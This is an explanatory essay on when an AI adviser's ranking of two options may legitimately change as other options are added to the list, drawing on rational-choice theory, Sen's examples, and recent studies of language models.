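# Justifying AI recommendations that depend on which options were listed

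## What it means for a ranking to depend on the menu

An AI adviser takes a list of options, such as treatments or pension funds, and recommends one. Suppose it recommends X when the list contains X and Y, but recommends Y when the list contains X, Y and Z. Adding Z has reversed the order of X and Y, even though the system doesn't recommend Z. Economists call a ranking like this *menu-dependent*. The *menu* is the set of options from which someone chooses or recommends. X and Y are the *focal pair*, the two options whose order we are examining as other options are added or removed.

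Several respectable decision rules produce this kind of switch by design, though it can look like a plain mistake. It also gives some power to whoever writes the list, since a seller of Y could cause the switch by adding a Z that nobody wants. Telling deliberate switches from mistakes takes exact definitions. Most of these come from the theory of rational choice, where economists since the 1930s have written down conditions that relate an agent's choice from one menu to its choice from another. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that theorists use the conditions both as marks of a rational agent and as hypotheses that an agent's behaviour can refute; we can apply them to an AI adviser in either way.

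### Choice functions and contraction consistency

A *choice function* C records what an adviser picks from every menu it might face. For a menu S, C(S) is a non-empty part of S. If the adviser may declare a tie, C(S) can contain several options. If the adviser always names exactly one, C(S) is a single option, which is the case Manzini and Mariotti (2004) study in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*. The function does not record the adviser's reasons. In the opening example, C({X, Y}) = X and C({X, Y, Z}) = Y.

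*Contraction consistency* requires that an adviser that picks an option from a menu still pick it when any of the other options are removed. The opening example breaks this condition because the adviser picks Y from the menu of three but X from {X, Y}. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) lists other names for the condition, including Sen's property alpha, the Chernoff axiom and "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but this report uses the last name for a different condition, described below.

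One adviser scores each fund separately, giving 8 to X, 6 to Y and 3 to Z, and recommends the fund with the highest score. It meets contraction consistency because removing a losing fund leaves the winner's score unchanged. Another adviser recommends the fund with the middle fee, or the cheaper fund when there are only two. If the fees are £10 for X, £20 for Y and £30 for Z, it picks Y from all three but X from {X, Y}, so it violates the condition.

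If an adviser always picks exactly one option from any menu drawn from a finite set, it satisfies contraction consistency exactly when it always picks the highest option on a single list ordered from best to worst. To build the list, we ask the adviser to choose from the full set and write its pick at the top. We then remove that option, ask again, write the answer second, and continue until no options are left. For any menu, the adviser picked the menu's highest-listed option from a set that contained the whole menu, so by contraction consistency it also picks that option from the menu. An adviser that violates the condition is not following any such list, even if it tells the user otherwise.

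When options can tie, contraction consistency can miss a change in ranking. Suppose the adviser calls every pair among X, Y and Z a tie, and then picks Y alone from the three. Contraction consistency holds, because Y is among its picks from {X, Y} and from {Y, Z}, but adding Z has moved X from level with Y to below it. This violates *expansion*, which requires that an option the adviser picks from each of two menus also be among its picks from the two combined. X is a pick from {X, Y} and from {X, Z} but not from {X, Y, Z}. As *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) recounts, the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that contraction and expansion together are equivalent to choosing the best elements of one underlying preference relation.

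A refusal can also break contraction consistency if we extend the definition to let C(S) be empty. An adviser breaks it, for example, by recommending Y from a long list but declining to recommend anything from {X, Y}.

### Luce's condition and regularity

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, and many decision systems report a probability for each option. The choice function then becomes a table of probabilities, where P(X) is the probability that the adviser picks X from the menu it is given.

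In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the condition that the odds P(X)/P(Y) do not depend on what else is on the menu, which this report calls *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. When all the probabilities are above zero, IIA is equivalent to every option having a fixed positive strength v and a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the menu. If the menu contains only X, with strength 6, and Y, with strength 4, then P(X) = 0.60 and P(Y) = 0.40. If Z is added with strength 2.5, the probabilities are 0.48 for X, 0.32 for Y and 0.20 for Z. The odds of X to Y are 3 to 2 on both menus, so IIA holds.

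Suppose Z is an exact copy of Y, a *clone*. A sensible adviser might leave X at 0.60 and split Y's 0.40 equally between Y and Z, giving each 0.20. This violates IIA, because the odds of X to Y rise from 1.5 to 3. Many people would say the adviser is right and the flaw is in IIA, because under IIA the clone would take part of its share from X. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. So violating IIA doesn't prove that advice is bad, even when no special decision rule is involved.

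The condition is attractive because it lets us work out the probabilities on any longer menu from pairwise odds alone. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of a small model that picks an answer from a list, uses IIA to combine the odds from separate two-option questions into predicted probabilities for the full list, which can then be compared with the model's actual answers.

Language models use Luce's formula to produce text, but this doesn't guarantee that their choices satisfy IIA. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word or symbol. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results. As Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the odds of X to Y within one prompt depend only on their two scores, but adding Z changes the prompt,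 and the model computes all its scores afresh. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *DeepHalo*, a model of human choice: if an option's score may vary with the menu, the softmax formula can reproduce any pattern of probabilities, because each score can be set to the logarithm of the desired probability. IIA also requires the gap between the scores of X and Y to stay the same from menu to menu, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

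*Regularity* is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of an option already there. Anything that satisfies IIA satisfies regularity, because the new option's strength adds to the total by which every strength is divided. In the example with strengths, X falls from 0.60 to 0.48 and Y from 0.40 to 0.32. The clone case also satisfies regularity, even though it violates IIA. A violation of regularity would be odder, such as P(X) rising from 0.60 to 0.70 when a Z that almost never wins is added.

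If an adviser always gives the same answer to the same menu, it recommends each option with probability 0 or 1, so regularity and contraction consistency are the same condition. The opening example violates this condition because the probability of recommending Y rises from 0 to 1 when Z is added.

### Three strengths of dependence

When options have probabilities, menu dependence can mean that a change in the menu reverses which of X and Y is more likely, changes the odds between them without reversing their order, or raises an option's own probability. The table gives made-up examples of each, all starting from a two-option menu where P(X) is 0.60 and P(Y) is 0.40.

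| What Z is | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Z) | Odds of X to Y | Ahead in the pair | Option whose probability rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the menu | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 1.5 | X | – |
| An unrelated option | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.5 | X | none |
| A copy of Y | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.0 | X | none |
| A worse version of X | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.8 | X | X |
| A copy of X | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Y | none |
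| A worse version of Y | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.58 | Y | Y |

A shift in the odds is the mildest of these, in the sense that it occurs whenever either of the other two does. If X and Y change places, their odds have crossed 1. If the probability of X or Y rises, their odds must also have changed, because with fixed odds both probabilities would shrink in proportion to make room for Z. But the odds can shift without either of the other two changes, as with the copy of Y, where the odds double, X stays ahead, and nothing becomes more probable than it was.

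With a copy of X on the list, an adviser that recommends the single most probable entry would now recommend Y, although X and its copy still hold 0.60 between them. X compares with Y just as it did before, but the adviser has split X's share across two entries and counted them separately. "A worse version of X" is a *decoy*, an option worse than X in every respect but not worse than Y in every respect, and people are known to respond to decoys roughly as that row shows.

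In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each label on a list. They took the correct label and its strongest wrong rival as the focal pair, then added a third label. When the third label was a paraphrase of the rival, the correct label's average probability in closely contested cases fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while the rival's fell from about 0.34 to about 0.24. On these averages, the odds of the correct label against the rival rose from 1.9 to 2.7, though the same label stayed ahead and neither probability went up, much as in the row for a copy of Y. Over all the items in one of their datasets, a set of banking queries, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed the top choice only 5 to 6% of the time, compared with about 1% when they repeated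 the same call. Jev would therefore have seemed nearly menu-independent to someone who looked only at its recommendations, but the shifts would have been more of a concern to someone who used its probabilities, for instance to send uncertain cases to a human.

Adding an option can also raise another option's probability without changing which one ranks first. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives illustrative figures for a language model answering a survey question about how important family is in one's life. With "not at all important" among the answers, the model might put 84% on "very important" and 7% on "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%. Adding an answer that almost no one would give thus raises the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 5:1 to 12:1. It also raises the probability of "very important" by nine percentage points, which violates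 regularity.

### Order effects and two namesakes

A menu is a set, so its options have no order until they are put in a list. An *order effect* is a change in choice caused by rearranging the same options, and it can be mistaken for menu dependence. For example, an adviser that always recommends the last item would make the same choices as in the opening example if the two lists read "Y, X" and "Z, X, Y". Menu dependence can also occur without order effects. In the choice model of Zhang and colleagues, an option's score can depend on which other options are present, but the model is built so that reordering the list doesn't change any option's score.

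To measure the effect of the options separately from the effect of their position, an experimenter has to average over orders or cancel the position effect. Buchanan and Foster put each two-option question twice, swapping which option is labeled A. Suppose the label A adds 0.5 to an option's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) and the model prefers X to Y by 0.3. The log-odds of A over B are then 0.8 when X is A and 0.2 when Y is A. Half the difference is 0.3, the preference without the label's effect. Rajput and colleagues instead ran all six orders of each three-option menu. In their data, the two effects were not always independent. A label similar to the wrong answer shifted the log-odds by 0.18 when it came first and by 0.10 when it came last.

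Two famous conditions have the same name as Luce's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that in Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, the candidates stay the same while the voters' preferences vary, and independence means that the group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, independence means that the parties still reach the same agreement if some of the other possible agreements are removed. This is contraction consistency for a procedure that selects a single outcome.

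### Why cycles force menu dependence

Some advisers cannot avoid menu dependence because their preferences between pairs of options form a cycle. For example, an adviser might compare treatments on three criteria and prefer whichever wins on more of them. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z on effectiveness; Y, Z, X on safety; and Z, X, Y on cost. Then X beats Y on effectiveness and cost, Y beats Z on effectiveness and safety, and Z beats X on safety and cost. This is the paradox of majority voting, with criteria in place of voters.

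Whatever the adviser recommends from all three options, it violates contraction consistency, which requires the option picked from three to win every pair it belongs to. X loses to Z on the menu {X, Z}, Y loses to X on {X, Y}, and Z loses to Y on {Y, Z}. Declaring a three-way tie also violates the condition, because X would then be among the picks from all three but not from {X, Z}. The argument works for a cycle of any length, because when the menu contains exactly the members of the cycle, each of them loses to another in a pair.

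Narrowing the list in rounds doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which pairs are compared first. Suppose the adviser picks X from {X, Y}, Y from {Y, Z}, and Z from {X, Z}. If the first round uses {X, Y} and {Y, Z}, X and Y advance and X wins the final. If it uses {X, Z} and {Y, Z}, Z and Y advance and Y wins.

Cycles are sufficient for menu dependence but not necessary. The adviser that likes middle fees has no cycles, since it prefers the cheaper fund in every pair and departs from that ranking only when a third fund is listed. Buchanan and Foster found something similar in twelve language models choosing between investment portfolios. When the models compared three portfolios in pairs, their rankings were almost always consistent, scoring between 0.857 and 1.000, where 1 means no cycles. The same models did much worse when the experimenters added a third portfolio that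 was plainly inferior to both of the others. On a scale where 1 means that the odds between the original two stay the same and 0.5 corresponds to a change by a factor of three, the models averaged between 0.122 and 0.920, and a check for cycles would have missed most of this menu dependence.

### Stated and unstated dependence

The definitions so far describe only what an adviser does. Whether anyone can defend it depends partly on the source of the dependence. Dependence is *stated* when it follows from a rule that someone wrote in advance and that refers, explicitly or implicitly, to the other options on the menu. It is *unstated* when no one wrote such a rule or intended its effect, and people can discover it only by varying the list and checking whether the ranking changes.

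Manzini and Mariotti give an example of this kind. An arbitrator dividing an asset first rules out any division that is worse for everyone than another available one, then picks the fairest of those that remain. Suppose X gives the two claimants 5 and 5, Y gives them 4 and 7, and Z gives them 10 and 6, and the fairest division is the one with the smallest gap. Between X and Y, neither is worse for both claimants, and X is fairer, so the arbitrator picks X. Once Z is added, X is ruled out because both claimants do better under Z. Y has a gap of 3 and Z a gap of 4, so the arbitrator picks Y. This matches the opening example exactly, and anyone who knows the rule can follow each step. The rule also produces a cycle in pairs (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X), and Manzini and Mariotti prove that on a finite set, any procedure of successive elimination by fixed criteria must produce such a cycle if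 it breaks contraction consistency. Galeazzi and Marti (2023) show in *Choice Structures in Games* that minimising regret, the rule of keeping the worst possible shortfall small, is also menu-dependent by design.

A stated rule can explain a recommendation without justifying it. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) analyses choices in which one agent handles menus below a certain size and another handles the rest. An advice service might similarly send short lists to a cheap model and long lists to an expensive one that tends to favour different options. That rule would explain why the recommendation moved from X to Y, but would give the user no reason to prefer Y.

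Jev's scores depend on which options are listed, though nothing in its interface indicates this. Adding a news topic to a list of banking labels moved the log-odds between the two leading labels by about 0.2, more than the variation between identical runs, even though the topic itself drew at most 0.1% of the probability. Rajput and colleagues could only infer from the model's behaviour that it probably processes the whole list together and scores each label in light of the others.

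A careful arbitrator and an erratic model could produce the same choice table, so the table alone cannot settle which kind produced it. Sen argues more generally, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that no one can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as aims, values or norms. Choices can, however, refute a claim to be following a rule. The arbitrator's rule never allows X while Z is on the menu, so recommending X from such a menu even once would show that the rule wasn't being followed. Choices can also rule out a kind of procedure. No sequence of eliminations by fixed criteria can reproduce the choices of the adviser that picks middle fees. The cheapest fund is chosen over each rival when only the two are offered, so the first criterion that separates it from either rival must favour it, and no criterion could eliminate it from the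 menu of three.

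## When the other options can be a good reason

A written rule can account for a switch from X to Y without giving anyone a reason to accept it. A critic of menu-dependent advice might go further and argue that no such reason could exist:

1. To recommend X over Y is to say that the reasons favour X over Y.
2. Those reasons are features of X and Y.
3. Adding Z changes no feature of X or Y.
4. So adding Z should not reverse the advice.

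This is right for many choices. If pension funds X and Y hold the same shares and X charges less, adding a third fund to the list changes neither fact, so an adviser that then switches from X to Y has made a mistake on one list or the other. But all three premises have exceptions, and anyone who defends a switch needs to say which exception applies.

Premise 1 is safer for a choice between two options than for a choice among three. The adviser that compared treatments on three criteria preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it recommends Y from the full list, the recommendation can't mean that the reasons favour Y over X, because by the adviser's own criteria they favour X. It can mean only that the adviser had to name something. A similar problem arises with near-ties, where the reasons don't settle whether X or Y is better. An adviser that must name one may name X from the short list and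 Y from the long one. Neither answer is wrong, but it would be a mistake to present either as a verdict that one option beats the other. An honest adviser would report the cycle or the tie. The harder cases are those where the adviser holds that the reasons do favour Y once Z is on the list.

### Norms about choosing, and information in the menu

The best-known cases come from Sen and from a 1957 book by Luce and Howard Raiffa. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) retells one of Sen's, in which a guest has first pick from a plate of cake and politely takes the second-largest slice. She takes the small slice when the only other slice is a medium one. If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. So adding a slice she doesn't take reverses her choice between the other two.

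She turned down the medium slice at first because it was the largest on the plate. If we don't count being the largest as a feature of the slice, premise 2 is false, because her good reason wasn't a feature of either option. If we do count it, premise 3 is false, because the medium slice lost that feature when the large one was added. The critic could rescue the argument only by denying that politeness is a reason.

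In Sen's other case, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea and she accepts. She would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. In Luce and Raiffa's example, a waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant offers a diner fish or steak, and the diner orders fish. The waiter then returns to say they also have frogs' legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. He prefers steak to fish when the kitchen is good, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frogs' legs.

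Bhattacharyya and colleagues sort these cases by whether we can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. They use the term *menu-dependent information* when we can, as with a well-cooked steak or a host who doesn't take drugs, where the menu is only evidence about the steak or the host. They call "not the largest slice on the plate" a *menu-dependent criterion* because we can't state it without referring to the other slices.

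Information is an exception to the argument for a different reason than politeness is. Frogs' legs on the menu don't change the steak, so premises 2 and 3 can both be true if reasons are facts about the food. But the diner doesn't know those facts and has to rely on evidence, such as what else is on the menu. The conclusion follows from premise 3 only for an adviser that already knows everything relevant about X and Y.

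We can tell the two kinds apart by taking Z away. If the waiter returns to say that the frogs' legs have run out, the diner should still order the steak, because he has learned that the kitchen is good. If the host removes the large slice before the guest has chosen, she should go back to the small one. We could also supply the information directly. A diner who had already read in a trustworthy review that the kitchen is good would order steak from either menu. When an AI adviser's explanation is that Z was evidence of some fact, we can run the same check by putting that fact into both prompts. The adviser should then rank X and Y in the same order with or without Z.

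A menu's contents are evidence about the quality of the options only if something connects the two. Frogs' legs on a menu are evidence about the kitchen because the restaurant put them there. If the diner's companion wrote them in, the diner would learn nothing about the kitchen. Likewise, an AI adviser might reasonably infer something about a hospital from a rare procedure on the hospital's own list of treatments, but it could not infer the same thing if the patient had put the list together from online searches.

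Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the invitation to tea by separating what the guest chooses from what she cares about. Tea with a cocaine user and tea in a drug-free house are different outcomes, and when her host mentions only tea, she doesn't know which she would get. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that she values tea in a drug-free house at 10, staying at home at 6, and tea with a cocaine user at 0. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that her host uses cocaine, accepting is worth 8 on average, so she goes. If her host also offers cocaine, that chance rises to 100% and accepting is worth 0, so she stays at home even though her values haven't changed.

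Evidence from menus can even produce a cycle of choices. In *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996) describe a traveller who eats at a different restaurant on each of three evenings. She picks salmon over steak at the first, frogs' legs over salmon at the second, and steak over frogs' legs at the third. Her ranking never changes. From best to worst, it is good steak, frogs' legs, salmon and bad steak, and she takes frogs' legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen. Kirchsteiger and Puppe also consider any rule that picks one option from every pair, and picks the better one whenever the chooser is certain which it is. They prove that some beliefs will make the rule produce a cycle, even if those beliefs differ between menus by an arbitrarily small amount. So an auditor who finds a cycle in an adviser's pairwise choices can't rule out an innocent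 explanation just because the menus carried very little information. The result doesn't mean that every chooser's choices will form a cycle.

### Is it still the same option?

The critic can reply that the medium slice on a plate of two is not the same option as the medium slice on a plate of three. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that Sen's inconsistencies arise only because his descriptions leave out features crucial to the choice. If we call the slices "smallest", "next-to-largest" and "largest", the guest takes the next-to-largest from both plates. Neumann allows a description to include the plain facts the guest needs to apply the norm, such as rank by size, but not the norm itself.

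Baccelli and Mongin object that redescriptions save contraction consistency only trivially. Once the options differ from menu to menu, no menu is part of another, so the condition has nothing to apply to. This is true if we describe each slice by what it leaves for the other guests. But it seems wrong about Neumann's labels, because "next-to-largest" and "largest" both appear on the longer list as well, so the condition does apply and the guest meets it. The real problem with those labels is that they leave out how big the slices are, so they couldn't describe a guest who cares about both manners and cake and takes the largest slice when she is hungry enough.

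The reply doesn't help the original argument, because if adding a slice turns X into a different option, then premise 3 is false and the guest's switch was legitimate. The dispute is then about which redescriptions we should allow.

If we allow every redescription of the options, consistency rules nothing out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider describing every option as "X, chosen from exactly this menu". No option then appears on two menus, so nobody can violate contraction consistency, not even an adviser that picks at random. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without constraints on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". In a passage quoted in Jullien's *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (2013), Sen calls the method "quite hopeless" for comparing choices across menus. The same problem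 arises if we keep the options fixed and let the ranking vary. *Choice via Dual Ownership* recounts that economists have proved we can reproduce any choices from a finite set by using enough different rankings, each applied to some of the menus.

Including the whole menu in an option's description also picks out the wrong facts. It treats an apple from a bowl with ten pears and an apple from a bowl with eleven as different options, though the extra pear matters to nobody. It also misses relevant differences between situations with the same menu. Jullien imagines a dinner guest who can have an apple or nothing in each of three cases. He won't take the last apple from the plate, but he would accept it if the host handed it to him. He refuses it when a drunk guest hands it to him, shouting "to hell with good manners".

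Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose specifying when choosing X from one menu counts as the same act as choosing X from another. For the polite guest, taking an apple from any bowl with several apples might count as one option, and taking the last apple as another. Consistency then rules out some patterns of choice again. A guest who takes an apple from two apples and five pears, but a pear from three apples and five pears, is inconsistent, because neither bowl is down to its last apple. The proposal falls between treating all choices of X as the same act, which restores the original condition, and treating no two as the same, which allows every pattern of choice.

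Baccelli and Mongin compare several principles that philosophers have proposed for deciding which differences between outcomes count. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under a principle drawn from James Dreier's work, they count as different only if the person choosing actually prefers one. Baccelli and Mongin find problems with both but favour the second, because the first lets an observer excuse a choice with a reason that the chooser never had. When an AI gives advice, I expect the relevant preferences to be those of the person advised. If a saver doesn't care whether a fund's fee is the middle one, describing it as "the fund with the middle fee" doesn't make it a different option for her, even if the adviser's rule singles it out.

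### Norms that rule options out

Bossert and Suzumura keep the original descriptions of the options and change which options are compared. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that menu. The remaining options are *admissible*, and every menu must have at least one. Choices are *norm-conditionally rational* if, under some preference relation, the chooser always picks the admissible options that are at least as good as every other admissible option.

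In Sen's example of the last apple, a guest can take nothing (X) or the only apple in the basket (Y), and she takes nothing. When there is a second apple (Z), she takes Y. The norm against taking the last apple forbids Y on the menu {X, Y} but forbids nothing on {X, Y, Z}. We therefore can't infer from her first choice whether she likes apples, because X was the only admissible option. Her second choice shows that she likes Y at least as much as X, which is consistent with her first choice.

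The norm doesn't justify every choice she might make. Suppose the basket holds three apples and she takes nothing. The norm forbids none of the apples, so she has shown that she likes taking nothing at least as much as taking any of them. But then taking nothing should also have been among her picks when there were two apples, but she picked only Y. In Bossert and Suzumura's version of this check, one option is revealed to be at least as good as another if the person ever chose the first when the second was admissible. They prove that the choices are norm-conditionally rational if and only if the person picks every admissible option that she has revealed to be at least as good as all the other admissible ones.

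Norm-conditional rationality suits advice that has to follow professional rules. Suppose a clinic's AI adviser may recommend an unlicensed drug only if the list contains no licensed one. It recommends X, an unlicensed drug, over Y, watchful waiting. Someone then adds Z, a licensed drug whose side effects the patient has already said she won't accept. The rule now forbids X and the patient has ruled out Z, so the adviser switches to Y and is still norm-conditionally rational.

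Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the approach is too strict because it assumes that people never break a norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango at a party, even though he would leave the last pear. Some considerations also carry weight without forbidding anything. Luce and Raiffa describe an arbitrator who looks at how far each party falls short of the most it could have got. A large shortfall counts against a settlement, but there is no natural point at which it rules the settlement out.

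Another problem, I think, is that we can justify any choices if we can use any norm. For each menu, we could forbid everything the adviser didn't pick. Its picks would then pass the check automatically because they would be the only admissible options. Bossert and Suzumura put no limit on where norms come from, though they say they are not recommending arbitrary ones. So norm-conditional rationality is informative about an adviser only if someone wrote the norm down before looking at the adviser's choices, and even then it doesn't show whether the norm is good.

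### Reasons that mention the menu, and menus that change the reasons

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, treat each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to the chooser. A property can belong to the option alone, like being a big fruit, or to the menu alone, like including something with chocolate. It can also relate the two, like being the last fruit of its kind. They explain someone's choices by specifying which properties matter to that person in each context, along with one ranking of bundles that applies in every context.

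The menu can affect such a person in two ways. With *context-related* motivation, some of the properties that matter to them refer to the menu. With *context-variant* motivation, the menu changes which properties matter to them. Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with two party guests, Polite Pauline and Weak-willed William.

Pauline prefers any fruit that isn't the last of its kind to any fruit that is, and within each group she prefers bigger fruit. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, and so does William. When the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, Pauline still takes an apple, but William smells the chocolate, forgets his manners and takes the banana. Adding the pear reverses his choice between apple and banana, although he doesn't take the pear and the banana is still the last of its kind.

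Pauline's choices also depend on the menu. She takes the big banana when the only other fruit is one small apple, because she would be taking the last of a kind either way and the banana is bigger. If the host adds a second apple, she takes an apple. Pauline and William therefore both violate contraction consistency, but Pauline can point out that the second apple changed the choice, since taking an apple no longer means taking the last one, while William can only describe how the chocolate affected him.

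William's case shows that the original argument relies on an unstated assumption that the same reasons carry the same weight on both menus. The pear changes no feature of the apple or the banana, not even features that refer to the menu. It changes only how much William cares about politeness. The argument therefore succeeds against him unless the menu can give someone good grounds for weighing the reasons differently.

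The other options on a list may sometimes be a good reason to change a recommendation. Dietrich and List don't hold that context-variant motivation is always a failure of rationality. Suppose that Z is a pension fund that excludes arms manufacturers, and that seeing it reminds a saver how much she minds investing in them. Z is too expensive for her, but she now prefers Y, which holds few arms shares, to X, which holds many. Her objection to arms investments is a good reason to choose Y, but it was also one when the list contained only X and Y, and it will still be one if Z is withdrawn. The reminder therefore justifies correcting the earlier advice, but not a policy of recommending X to every such saver who lists only X and Y, and Y to every such saver who also lists Z.

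Choices alone often can't show which kind of motivation produced them. For example, a shopper may become more likely to choose Y when a shop adds a decoy that is worse than Y in every respect. She may care how many rivals an option beats, which is a reason that refers to the menu. Or the decoy may have drawn her attention to the particular respects in which Y beats it. Dietrich and List show that their framework can explain the pattern either way. They suggest deciding between such explanations by using other evidence, such as what people say about their choices, and by preferring explanations that involve few properties.

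They also face the problem that explanations in terms of reasons can be empty. If we may cite properties like "being X on this exact menu", we can explain any pattern of choice. They therefore require us to fix a plausible list of candidate properties first. An explanation that stays within that list is useful because it predicts choices from menus we haven't yet tried. Pauline's reason, for example, implies that she would take a banana from a basket of two big bananas and two small apples. We can hold an AI adviser to its stated reasons in the same way, by building new lists on which those reasons should change its recommendation and others on which they shouldn't.

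### What someone who controls the menu can do

Another argument against menu dependence is that it creates a safety risk, because whoever writes the list can steer the choice. If the adviser compares options in rounds, whoever orders the rounds may be able to steer the choice too. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of steering in AI shopping agents.

When preferences form a cycle, an exploiter can also charge for each step. Suppose a client owns X, and her adviser prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by enough to justify a £1 fee. A dealer offers to swap X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, charging £1 each time. The adviser recommends every swap, and the client ends up with X again and £3 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

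The dealer doesn't need a cycle if he can change the list. The adviser described earlier recommends the fund with the middle fee when there are three, and the cheaper fund when there are only two. The client holds X, which charges £10, and the alternative is Y, which charges £20. When the dealer adds Z at £30, the adviser recommends paying £1 to move to Y. When he withdraws Z, it recommends paying £1 to move back to X. He can repeat this for as long as the adviser treats each move as worth £1.

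But the pump doesn't work on everyone who violates contraction consistency. Luce and Raiffa's diner might pay to change his order from fish to steak when he hears about the frogs' legs, but he keeps the steak when they run out, so the waiter collects only once. The choices of Kirchsteiger and Puppe's traveller form a full cycle across three restaurants, yet no dealer could charge her for it, because the steak she chose on the third evening is a different steak from the one she turned down on the first. The guest with the cake is more vulnerable to the pump. If her host kept adding and removing a large slice before anyone started eating, she might pay a little each time to avoid holding the largest. She would lose money, but she would get something she wanted each time, like someone who pays to change seats whenever the sun moves.

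The money pump also works only on a fairly naive victim. An adviser that remembers the earlier swaps, or foresees the whole sequence, can refuse to trade. Some kinds of menu dependence therefore carry a risk of exploitation, which may be large when the dealer is an automated system that can make thousands of offers. But that risk doesn't show that the guest or the diner had a bad reason.

Consistency doesn't prevent all steering, because a seller can still steer a perfectly consistent adviser by leaving the best option off the list. But if the adviser always names one option, contraction consistency guarantees that adding an option changes the recommendation only if the adviser recommends the new option. A seller therefore can't change the recommendation by adding options the adviser would never pick. Sen (2012) criticizes consistency conditions in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency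 of choice bizarre?* but accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons for using them. Protection against planted options seems to me one of the better ones.

A menu is also weaker evidence when the seller controls it. A restaurant that knows what a diner infers from frogs' legs on a menu can list them and always be out of them. If a seller can easily add options and knows what an adviser will infer from them, the adviser should stop drawing the inference. Whether a fact about a list is a good reason for a recommendation can therefore depend on whether a neutral body or a seller compiled the list.

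### A test for the switch

These cases suggest testing whether the adviser can name a fact about the menu that the person advised would accept as a reason for ranking Y above X. This test follows Sen in relying on something outside the choices themselves, in this case the values of the person who will live with the result.

The fact needs to be true, and it needs to be what makes the difference. The adviser should also switch on other lists where the fact holds, and only on those. The person should also know that the adviser would have recommended X from the shorter list. Otherwise the test would be too easy to pass, because a fluent explanation could satisfy someone who has no idea that the advice would have been different without Z. People are good at finding reasons for what they are about to do. Dietrich and List cite the psychologists Tversky, Eldar Shafir and Itamar Simonson, who held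 that people facing a hard choice "often seek and construct reasons" to justify it.

The diner would presumably accept "a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can probably cook a steak" as a reason, and the guest would accept "that is no longer the largest slice". William, after thinking about it calmly, would not accept "there was chocolate in the room". The saver might accept a middle fee as a sign of a fair price if she can't judge funds herself and the list covers the whole market, but she probably wouldn't if she knew that one company had written all three entries.

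The test is too narrow where a norm protects other people. The norm of leaving the last dose of a scarce drug for someone sicker could be a good one even if a patient might not accept it. An adviser that follows such a norm should say it is doing so for the sake of others, and shouldn't present Y as better for her.

The clinic's adviser has more trouble justifying its recommendation, because it would have to tell the patient that it can't recommend the unlicensed drug when the list includes a licensed one, even though she has already refused the licensed one. She could fairly ask why a drug she won't take should count. If the clinic has no answer, it could change the rule so that a licensed drug rules out unlicensed ones only if it is acceptable to the patient. The adviser would then recommend X from both lists.

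## Rules that minimise regret

*Minimax regret* is the best-known decision rule designed so that the ranking of two options can depend on which others are listed. For each option, it finds the largest shortfall from the best available result across all possible states of the world, then picks the option with the smallest such shortfall. The statistician Leonard Savage set it out in 1951. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, cite proposals to use it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. It appeals to planners mainly because they can use it when nobody can agree how likely the different futures are.

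To apply the rule, which uses no probabilities, we list the possible states and find the best result that any option on the menu gives in each. An option's *regret* in a state is that best result minus the option's own result. We pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a saver is choosing a fund, and her gain on each £100 depends on whether interest rates fall (state 1) or rise (state 2).

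| Fund | Gain in state 1 | Gain in state 2 | Regrets without Z | Largest | Regrets with Z | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 0 and 3 | **3** | 0 and 7 | 7 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 and 0 | 4 | 4 and 4 | **4** |
| Z | 0 | 9 | – | – | 8 and 0 | 8 |

With only X and Y on the menu, X could leave her £3 short of the better fund and Y could leave her £4 short, so the rule picks X. Adding Z raises the best result in state 2 from £5 to £9, so in that state X's regret rises from £3 to £7 and Y's from £0 to £4. Y's largest regret is still £4, so the rule now picks Y. Z comes last because it could leave her £8 short.

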